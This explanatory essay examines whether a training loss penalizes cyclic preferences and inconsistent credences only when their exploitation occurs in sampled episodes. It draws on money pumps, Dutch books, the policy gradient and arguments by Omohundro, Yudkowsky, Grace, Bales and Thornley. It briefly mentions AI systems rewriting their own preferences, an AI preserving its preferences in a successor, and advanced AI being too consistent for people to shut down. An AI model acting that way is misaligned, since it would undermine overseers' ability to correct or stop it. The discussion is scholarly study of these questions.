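# Why a training loss penalizes inconsistent preferences only when their exploitation appears in training

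## Money pumps, Dutch books and what a training loss measures

An agent's preferences are consistent when a single ranking of outcomes could produce all its choices, and its beliefs are consistent when a single assignment of probabilities could produce all its stated degrees of confidence. Decision theorists usually treat this consistency as a minimum standard of rationality. Their best-known argument for it is that a trader who knows where an agent's preferences conflict can offer it a series of trades, each of which it welcomes, that leaves it with less money than it had at the start.

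Training an AI system means adjusting it repeatedly so that it scores better on some measure, and the score depends only on what the system does during training. Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that training should remove preferences that lead an agent to pay money and gain nothing, because such an agent should score badly. The prediction is plausible, but it assumes that the agent meets a trader who exploits those preferences during training, which may never happen.

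### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one cent. The agent prefers C, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C and one cent, and the agent pays again. Finally, the trader offers A for B and one cent, and the agent pays a third time. After three swaps the agent holds A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

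A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of something it values and nothing gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces an early version of the argument to Davidson and colleagues in 1955. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a new professor who bribes his dean $20 each time to exchange one contract for another. After three exchanges, he has the contract he was first offered and $60 less. The size of the bribe hardly matters. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it.

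The agent in this story treats each offer as the only choice it will ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that knows the whole plan and looks ahead does better. It can predict that at the third offer it would give up B and a cent to get A back, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and less money. It would rather keep C, so it takes the first swap and refuses the second. It has then made an ordinary purchase, paying one cent for something it prefers.

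Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. In his "Upfront Money Pump", the agent again starts with A and knows everything in advance. It can pay a little at once to keep A, which ends the trading. If it refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. The agent foresees that it would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B, and it prefers to pay. It pays for A when it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

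The myopic agent loses nothing in the same sequence. It sees no reason to pay for what it already has, refuses B because it prefers A, and accepts C. Each sequence exploits only one of the two agents, although both have the same cyclic preferences. Gustafsson claims only that an agent with such preferences would lose in *some possible* situation. That is enough to show that the preferences are irrational, which is his purpose, but it doesn't show that the agent will lose in the situations it actually meets.

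An agent can do this to itself even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an explainer from the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange. Her strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. If she had made no trades, she would have three more apples and the same number of oranges. That is a better outcome whatever an orange is worth to her, as long as she values apples at all.

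### A Dutch book

A bookmaker can exploit inconsistent beliefs in the same way. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The agent would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, so the bookmaker sells it both for $1.20.

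| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Ticket on no rain, bought for $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Both tickets | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for tickets that are certain to return $1, even though each ticket was fair by the credence that set its price. The rain ticket's expected profit was 0.7 × $0.30 − 0.3 × $0.70 = $0, and the other ticket's was also zero. A set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. If the two credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead.

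The general result is the Dutch book theorem. If an agent's betting odds break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists when the odds obey the axioms and the bets allowed are suitably limited.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is guaranteed only if somebody places and settles the bets. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet. A confused bookmaker might take the wrong side of both tickets and give the agent a sure 20 cents.

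*Exploitation* is a loss that an agent actually suffers because its choices are inconsistent, whether or not anyone arranged it. *Exploitability* is the most that an ideal opponent could gain from the agent as it stands. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures exploitability as the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, which is ten cents for the rain credences. This figure depends only on the credences, so it is still ten cents on a day when nobody bets and exploitation is zero.

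### Representing an agent by a utility function

Decision theorists describe a consistent agent by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. When there are finitely many options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A). The preferences of the agent with the three-cent problem are not transitive. A utility function for them would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

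An option's *expected* utility under uncertainty is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it is the quantity to compare when choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being wet has utility 0, being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it.

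An agent is *representable as maximizing expected utility* when utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent choosing between lotteries with known odds meets this definition exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would not accept even a tiny chance of it for the sake of a gain. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, not reverse the preference between them.

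Whether an agent can be represented as maximizing a utility function depends on the pattern of its choices. Such an agent need not contain a utility function or calculate anything, and several philosophers have objected to arguments that infer these internal features from the pattern of choices.

Independence is the axiom people most famously violate. In Arbital's version of the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. Arbital also shows how to exploit these preferences. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first pair behind a coin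 toss, so a person with these preferences will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble before the toss and, if the toss goes well, another penny to switch back to the $1 million.

Each of the two answers is sensible alone, and the problem appears only when one compares answers given in different *contexts*. A context is everything the agent has in view when it makes one choice. For a language model, that is the prompt, the exchange so far, and the options. A *cross-context inconsistency* is a set of choices or credences in different contexts that no single ranking of outcomes, or no single probability assignment, could produce.

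### What a training loss is

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training consists of changing the parameters.

To know which way to change them, developers need a score. A training procedure samples some stretch of behaviour, scores it, and uses the score for an update. That stretch is an *episode*. The training loss is the average score over the sampled episodes, with lower numbers counting as better:

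L(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of episodes in the sample, and each ℓ for the score of one episode. When the task is to predict text, the usual score for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. The score is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1.

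The word "loss" can be confusing here. A training loss is a score, and an agent's loss of three cents affects it only if the score counts money.

To lower the average, gradient descent first calculates, for each parameter, how the average would change if that parameter rose by a tiny amount. These rates of change together form the gradient. The method then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the average, draws a fresh sample and repeats, many thousands of times.

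In reinforcement learning, the model acts, and a person, another model or a program gives the whole episode a reward. The update then makes the choices in well-rewarded episodes more likely and those in badly rewarded episodes less likely. The loss can be defined as the average reward with its sign reversed. Unlike in text prediction, where the model learns to match existing text, the model's own choices help determine which episodes occur, so a model that never accepts a trade produces no examples of trades that went wrong.

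### The episodes a language model meets

The first and largest part of training uses passages of text, mostly written by people. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and each prediction gets its own score. The loss adds up these scores and has no term comparing one prediction with another.

Later in training, the model writes a reply to a prompt, and a human rater, or a second model trained to imitate human ratings, gives the whole reply a single score. A reply to a different prompt is a separate episode, even if the two replies contradict each other. If the model tells one user that the chance of rain is 70% and another that the chance of dry weather is 50%, each reply is scored separately.

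Conversations run for several turns, in which the user objects to a reply or changes the request and the model answers again with the earlier turns in its context. Developers may score each reply separately or the conversation as a whole. The difference matters here because three swaps fit easily into one conversation.

Training can also include long tasks with tools, such as repairing a fault in a large program. The model searches the files, edits some of them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries something else, perhaps for hundreds of steps. The reward may arrive only at the end, when a set of automatic tests passes or fails, so the model gets one number for all of its choices.

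So the kinds of episode differ in how many choices one score covers, and a money pump needs at least two choices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. A shopper buys one unit of a first good at $1 and two units of a second at $2 each. Later the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two of the first and one of the second. The shopper has spent $10. Buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8, and a trader who noticed could have pocketed the $2 difference. Neither purchase is a mistake by itself, since a person may want more of the pricier good that day. The waste appears only when you compare the two purchases, so the next question is whether training ever scores such choices together.

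## The view that training pushes AI systems towards consistency in general

Most writers who expect AI systems to become consistent argue that an agent with conflicting preferences wastes time, money or some other resource in its ordinary work, even when no trader exploits it. They think there will be a reason to remove this waste, but they disagree about who or what would remove it, and the training loss is only one candidate.

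### A system that repairs itself

Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument. He claimed that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to improve itself, and another is to act more like the rational agent in economics textbooks, which maximizes expected utility.

It isn't obvious why a neural network should end up with consistent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms, which a system with a complicated development need not obey. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, therefore restated the theory in terms of resources. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work). A *vulnerability* is anything that uses these resources with no benefit by the system's own standards.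 His example is an agent with circular preferences among three Californian cities, which keeps driving from one to the next although nobody is cheating it.

A system that understands its own design can find this loop and has a reason to remove it. Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that an improvement in efficiency uses resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs. A chess-playing system with the circular preference would lose playing time each time it went around the loop, so removing the loop would improve its chess. He concluded that rational systems are "a kind of attracting surface" for self-improving ones, meaning that self-improving systems move towards rationality as they repair themselves, wherever they start.

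The argument depends on foresight, which Omohundro illustrated with a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. In a world full of such bumpers, he said, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. But evolution makes animals rational "only in the situations that actually occur", and this bird's ancestors had never met a bumper. In the later *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) extended the point to economic competition, which also works only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. By contrast, a self-improving AI would look for and remove every possible weakness, unless the repair took too many resources.

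A training loss is like evolution in this respect, because no step in gradient descent searches for preferences that would lead to poor results in an episode outside the sample. Omohundro's argument therefore predicts consistency in a system that inspects and rewrites itself. For a system shaped only by training, his remarks about evolution suggest consistency only in the kinds of situation that training contained.

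Humans don't fit the broad prediction well. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, objects that people are not expected utility maximizers and don't often try to become more rational. Financial traders probably come closest, but only in their professional work. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) had already explained that humans differ because they cannot change themselves just by deciding to, as a self-improving program could. This explanation preserves the prediction for self-improving systems, but the argument then depends on a system being able to rewrite itself. Traders also fit the narrower prediction, since they are most consistent where inconsistency costs them money.

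### Two wards and one budget

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote the explainer on Arbital, makes an argument that doesn't require a system to rewrite itself. He starts with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert's options include a liver transplant that costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically, which costs $10,000 and is expected to save a hundred.

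Yudkowsky claims that if Robert succeeds, his choices will look as though he puts one price on a life. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more. If no single price fits his choices, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently.

Suppose, for example, that a manager has $10 million. She can save ten patients in one ward for $1 million each and forty in another for $50,000 each. She spends it all on the first ten and refuses the other forty.

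| | First ward, $1 million per life | Second ward, $50,000 per life | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's choices | $10 million, 10 lives | $0, 0 lives | 10 |
| Same budget, rearranged | $8 million, 8 lives | $2 million, 40 lives | 48 |

Her choices don't fit any single price for a life. Paying $1 million implies that she values a life at $1 million or more, while refusing to pay $50,000 implies that she values it at no more than $50,000. Because of this inconsistency, thirty-eight fewer people are saved, even though nobody has offered her a bad trade or profited from her.

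She might reply that patients in the first ward matter more. If each of them counted for more than twenty in the second, her choices would be consistent. Yudkowsky allows that an administrator may value a child's life above a seventy-year-old's, but the administrator then has to apply that valuation consistently. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up two children to save four old people. Like Alice with her apples, he has lost something for nothing, because four fewer old people survive and no additional children do.

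Yudkowsky points out some minor gaps in the argument. A very good option may cost more than the whole budget, and the last few million dollars may not divide neatly among the remaining options. The price, like a utility function, also need not be something anyone has in mind. If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and sees none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

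The example depends on a shared resource. Suppose a donor has given $10 million that only the first ward may spend, and the second ward has a small grant that it has already spent on even cheaper treatments. The first ward still pays $1 million per life, and the second still turns down patients at $50,000. The manager can't do any better, because she can't move the money. The same is true of a language model that tells one hospital to pay for the transplant and tells another, in a separate conversation, that $50,000 is too much for a life. The two answers may conflict, but they don't draw on a common budget.

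In his Stanford talk, Omohundro gave the general rule for dividing a shared resource. Suppose two computer programs share a fixed amount of memory S. If the first gets s, the second gets S − s, and the total running time is

T₁(s) + T₂(S − s)

where T₁ and T₂ are the times the two programs take with a given amount of memory. Each program runs faster with more memory, but usually by less and less. To find the best division, set the derivative with respect to s to zero, which gives T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s). In words, a little more memory should speed up both programs equally. If another megabyte would save the first program five seconds and the second only one, moving a megabyte from the second to the first saves about four seconds. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to the sizes of the heart and lungs and to the budgets of companies. The hospital manager violates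 it badly, since another million dollars buys one life in the first ward and would buy twenty in the second.

Yudkowsky concedes that no agent has enough computing power to make perfectly consistent choices in complicated problems. A very capable system might still waste resources in ways too subtle for people to see, but he predicts that if we can't see the waste, its behaviour will look consistent to us.

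*There are no coherence theorems* sets out and criticizes an argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility. The first premise is that agents that can't be represented this way are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and the second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue such strategies. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have both criticized the argument. For a trained AI system, the argument depends heavily on the second premise, because something has to stop the system from pursuing dominated strategies.

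### How the pressure could reach a system

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes three ways the incentives behind consistency theorems could affect agents in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She notes that the theorems don't change agents by themselves. But an agent could reform its own preferences in response to the incentives. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, could favour consistent agents. Or consistent agents could outcompete inconsistent ones.

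In Omohundro's account, AI systems become more consistent by reforming themselves. Grace illustrates this with an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. The assistant agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, but could have had the ordinary membership for $5. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it makes these decisions.

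AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that any behaviour maximizes *some* utility function, so perhaps the assistant wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. Grace replies that what happens inside the system matters. She imagines two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple has settled the argument. In the same way, an assistant with conflicting preferences has a reason to change even if an observer could invent a goal that fits its behaviour.

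However, self-reform depends on four conditions, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace was the primary author. The agent has to be able to detect the conflict, the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss has to motivate the agent to become consistent, and the agent has to be able to change its own preferences. The third condition is not trivial, because an agent that has paid to go round in a circle liked every step and could conclude that losing the money was good.

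Unlike this self-repair, selection by the process that makes the agent works through a training loss. Gradient descent can remove an inconsistency without the model detecting it or trying to fix it, so this route requires much less of the model than self-reform does. But it works only if the inconsistency worsens the score in episodes sampled during training. Developers can also intervene deliberately, for instance by spotting a contradiction and adding training examples that correct it. The loss then drives the correction, but only because the developers foresaw the problem.

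Competition also usually happens outside the loss. A company whose purchasing system wastes money may lose business to a rival with a better one, and customers may stop using the worse system without anyone retraining it. Competition affects the loss only when developers include it in training or use its results to train the next system.

Grace develops the argument mainly for self-reform. She expects the other two routes to be similar but writes that she hasn't thought them through, so the case for the training route is the least developed. She claims only that there is *some* force towards consistency, and that nobody knows how strong it is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still give conflicting answers to Allais's gambles. Grace is cautious about drawing conclusions from this, because well-designed computers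 have quickly done things that took humans all that time. Even so, according to the AI Impacts page, the force may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

### When nobody runs the pump

Choices already conflict in ordinary work, which is the best reply to the objection that nobody will offer an AI system three bad swaps in a row during training. Grace describes a company that rotates through three chief executives who value everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. The executives waste a great deal of effort, even though none of them is trying to thwart the others. Yudkowsky similarly notes on Arbital that the penny in a money pump can stand for time, which is lost without making anyone else richer.

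Long training tasks can have the same structure as the hospital example. Suppose a model has 100 steps in which to repair a program, and its score is the number of faults it fixes. Five faults in one file take 20 steps each, and ten faults in another take 2 steps each. A model that spends every step on the first file fixes five faults. If it spent 20 steps on the second file and 80 on the first, it would fix fourteen. The inconsistent use of steps lowers the score even though no adversary is present, so training can penalize it.

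This also limits how much a successful system can be losing to inconsistency. If the best possible average score on a set of tasks is 100 and a system gets 97, inconsistency can't be lowering its score by more than 3 points on average, since removing it couldn't take the score above 100. That limit shrinks as systems get better at the tasks. But it applies only to those tasks and to losses that the score counts. For example, if unused steps earn nothing, a model that has finished the repair can waste the rest of them without lowering its score.

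People who hold the general view can answer that training tasks are becoming so varied that training will miss few conflicts between preferences. A model that has to ration time on one task, money on another and memory on a third will often face situations where two of its preferences compete for the same resource. Training may also produce one general habit of weighing trade-offs more easily than a separate correction for every pair of choices. This last claim is a guess about how training generalizes, and the general view relies heavily on it, because a system in use will face combinations of choices that none of its training tasks contained.

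## The view that training punishes only the losses that occur in it

An inconsistency can change a model's parameters only by changing a score, and training computes scores only for episodes that took place. Some writers therefore expect an AI system to keep cyclic preferences or contradictory credences as long as they don't worsen its scores in training. They accept that such a system would lose money in some possible situation, but the parameter updates don't depend on losses in situations that never occur in training.

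### Two prompts in supervised training

In supervised training, each example pairs a context x with the output y that the model should give. For text prediction, y is the next token. With N examples, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) × [log p_θ(y₁|x₁) + … + log p_θ(y_N|x_N)]

where p_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to output y in context x. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

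∇L(θ) = −(1/N) × [∇log p_θ(y₁|x₁) + … + ∇log p_θ(y_N|x_N)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Each term contains exactly one context. Since x₁ and x₂ never appear in the same term, no term measures whether the two answers fit together.

In the Dutch book example, one prompt asks whether it will rain tomorrow, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Another asks whether it will stay dry, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. If it rains, the right answers are "yes" and "no", and the two losses are −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36 and −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Lowering the second credence to 0.3 would make the pair consistent and cut the second loss to 0.36. Lowering it to 0.1 would cut that loss further, to 0.11, but make the pair inconsistent again. The loss depends on how well each answer matches the weather, and consistency between the credences doesn't reduce it any further. Training on many days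 of weather may still make the two credences consistent.

### Two choices in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's choices form a *trajectory*, written τ, which is the complete record of what it saw and did in one episode. At step t the model takes action a_t, and its context at that moment is the history h_t. Its *policy*, π_θ(a_t|h_t), is the probability that it takes that action given that history. R(τ) is the reward for the whole episode. Training tries to raise the average reward

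J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

where P_θ(τ) is the probability that trajectory τ occurs and the sum runs over all possible trajectories.

The parameters affect J only through these probabilities. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P_θ(τ) = P_θ(τ) × ∇log P_θ(τ). The probability of a trajectory is a product of the model's probabilities for its own actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens in response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out because it doesn't depend on θ. The result is the *policy gradient*:

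∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|h_t)]

Here E is the average over the trajectories the model produces, which training estimates from a sample, and Σ_t sums over the steps of one trajectory. Now two contexts can appear in the same term, because a single reward multiplies every step of an episode. The reward scores two choices together only if both are on the same trajectory and R depends on both.

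Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* adds prices to Omohundro's example of circular preferences among three cities. Taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, from San Francisco to San Jose, and from San Jose back to Berkeley cost $50 each. Suppose an AI assistant has these preferences and books rides for other people.

| What one episode contains | What the score measures | Effect of the inconsistency on the score |
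|---|---|---|
| Advice about one ride | A rater's approval of the reply | None |
| One user's whole day | Whether the user ends up in Berkeley | None |
| One user's whole day | Whether the user ends up in Berkeley, minus fares | $150 lower |

Training penalizes an assistant for booking three taxis that take a user in a loop only when all three bookings occur in one episode and the score counts the fares. When three users in different cities each ask for advice, the rater sees three sensible replies in separate episodes. When the assistant plans one user's day, all three bookings lie on one trajectory, but a score based only on the final location is the same whether the user took three taxis or stayed at home.

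Many training methods subtract from R the average reward of several replies to the same prompt. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't compare replies to different prompts. To make that comparison, developers have to add a term to the objective.

The average also weights each trajectory by how often it occurs. If one episode in a million contains a trader who leads the assistant around the loop, the average score falls by $0.00015. A training run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including that trader, in which case the sampled gradient contains no information about the problem.

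People who expect training to produce general consistency can accept all of this. The hospital manager's budget meets both conditions without any trader, since she makes all her choices in one episode and the number of lives saved depends on all of them. Longer tasks also contain many more pairs of choices that could conflict, with three pairs in an episode of three choices and 44,850 in an episode of 300. How much inconsistency training removes therefore depends on which conflicts the episodes contain and whether the resulting waste lowers the score.

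A system may also become consistent without being penalized for inconsistency. Every context uses the same parameters, so an update that improves the answer to one prompt usually changes the answers to others. If the model makes a single internal estimate of the chance of rain and uses it for both weather questions, correcting one answer also corrects the other, perhaps even for wordings that training never sampled. This generalization depends on how the model computes its answers. Generalization can also spread errors. A model that has learned to agree with whatever a question suggests may give too high a credence both to rain and to dry weather.

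### Whether full immunity is worth having

The best-developed published argument that advanced AI may remain exploitable is about the benefits and drawbacks of becoming consistent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as humans across cognitive work) will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. He denies both that such systems must avoid all exploitation and that avoiding exploitation would require them to maximize expected utility.

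He argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone has to know what they are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to do so. If the system has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, a trader without any of the mineral can't exploit them. Consistent preferences also don't protect against a determined trader's other methods, such as lying or using better knowledge of the stock market.

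Making a system's preferences consistent makes it immune to exploitation, but that effort could instead improve, say, its understanding of financial markets. It also takes computing power, as Yudkowsky concedes, although a system could use less by relying on approximations or coarser descriptions of the world.

Bales adds a less obvious drawback of removing the inconsistency, which arises when one AI system trains its successor. Suppose the original prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences can't have all three of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C and pay to get A. The original prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse result. The original may therefore have a reason to leave the inconsistency in place.

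The example of company boards suggests that organizations can do well without fully consistent preferences. Suppose a board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be transitive, but under majority voting the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Competitive companies still use majority votes, presumably because such cycles rarely cause trouble or because voting has other advantages. Bales calls this sort of evidence suggestive rather than decisive.

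 Boards show that an organization can survive with exploitable preferences, but not that it leaves a loss uncorrected once the loss has happened.

The formulas for training give a stronger version of Bales's point about benefits than his own cost-benefit argument does. A hypothetical loss adds exactly zero to the gradient, so training has no tendency to remove the inconsistency behind it, even when removing it would have no drawbacks. Bales makes the connection to training in a footnote, where he notes that because developers optimize a system in a training environment, one might expect it to approximate an expected utility maximizer in similar environments.

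He accepts that an agent can also lose money with no exploiter present, but this is a reason to be immune only to losses that are likely to arise naturally. A commenter on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* similarly asked who would money-pump a superintelligence. The commenter suggested that financial markets might punish some inconsistencies, but that a system that learned to avoid losses there might not apply the lesson to all its other preferences. Another commenter answered that nobody needs to predict perfect consistency. The usual prediction is that advanced AI will be consistent enough that people can't, for instance, rely on its inconsistencies to shut it down.

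Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that optimization can remove inconsistencies without anyone targeting irrationality as such, as long as particular cases produce losses that the agent or its programmers recognize. He adds that any large inconsistency simple enough for people to foresee would also be easy for the agent to eliminate.

However, Yudkowsky allows for an exception when the process that produces an advanced agent is sure to leave some form of inconsistency uncorrected. Training on a loss with no term joining two contexts seems to be such a process. He adds that the agent's own self-improvement would also have to leave the inconsistency in place. Both sides can then agree that the loss wouldn't remove the inconsistency, but they still disagree about whether the agent would remove it.

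Bales's other denial concerns continuity, the axiom about risking very bad outcomes. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a terrible outcome, or a 1% risk, or a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The agent has no guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a lower risk, though paying may look foolish. An AI system designed to promote wellbeing might behave this way if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such a system could avoid every money pump and still fail to maximize expected utility in the standard sense.

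Supporters of the general view can give up continuity without losing much, because mathematicians have built formal models of agents that don't require it. Bales agrees that they can give it up but worries that such models may allow too many kinds of behaviour to be useful for prediction.

### Thornley's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Thornley's objection would apply even if training contained every possible money pump. He argues that there is no theorem that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about dominated strategies. Under the *complete class theorem*, roughly, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that treats every circumstance as possible. But this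 theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The argument for consistent preferences is weakest on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete. He argues that an agent with such gaps can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down.

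Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he could supply the missing steps. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would have no reason to object. Adding these steps to the complete class theorem would give a theorem of the kind Thornley says doesn't exist.

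Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cycles, which is weaker than proving transitivity, and that his agent's rule about rejected options would stop the swaps. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was inconsistent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He added that his agent has real preferences between some options and could be arbitrarily powerful.

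Thornley's reply answers the logical challenge, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce agents like his. He conceded elsewhere in the comments that people who built the most powerful agent they could, with little understanding of it, might well get something close to an expected utility maximizer. Bales also suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour.

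Another commenter pointed out that a very powerful AI system could be consistent everywhere except in one situation that never comes up. Thornley replied that "the relevant situations may not arise" is a different objection from his. The commenter's objection would hold even if Yudkowsky could prove that every inconsistent agent is exploitable, because the gradient would include only the exploitation that occurred in the sampled episodes.

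### Whether behaviour can reveal an inconsistency

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) raised the further difficulty that real behaviour hardly ever tests whether an agent is consistent. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, he points out that the axioms of expected utility apply to an agent's preferences between hypothetical options at a single moment. An observer sees only a limited series of actual choices, spread over time, and has to decide what counts as an outcome.

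If an outcome is a complete history of the world, Shah's objection applies, and the passenger may simply have wanted a round trip. If an outcome is the state of the world at one instant, a trip that ends where it began looks wasteful, but the passenger never returns to exactly the same state, because they are slightly older and remember the journey. This definition also excludes some ordinary goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for the next thousand years, because there may be no single instant that contains evidence of whether the author succeeded.

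People usually ignore small differences between situations. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most observers will call you inconsistent, even though you now remember refusing. Ngo objects that the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory. He later noted that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but he stood by the broad argument.

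Grace replies that consistency can matter without making any behaviour impossible, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely than others. She also considers an AI system that pays $15 for a red ball because it is Tuesday, when its owner has just refused to pay $13 for one. The system may value red balls more on Tuesdays, which is consistent. But the system and its owner together have done worse than they could have, so the owner has a reason to change the system.

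Training largely avoids Ngo's problem of deciding what counts as an outcome, because R(τ) assigns a number to each complete trajectory. The penalty therefore depends on the developers' score, which may differ from the agent's preferences. If developers subtract taxi fares from the reward, training penalizes the round trip even when the agent wanted to see all three cities, but if they ignore fares, training doesn't penalize it even when the agent would consider the money wasted.

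## Whether an inconsistency is already penalized one context at a time

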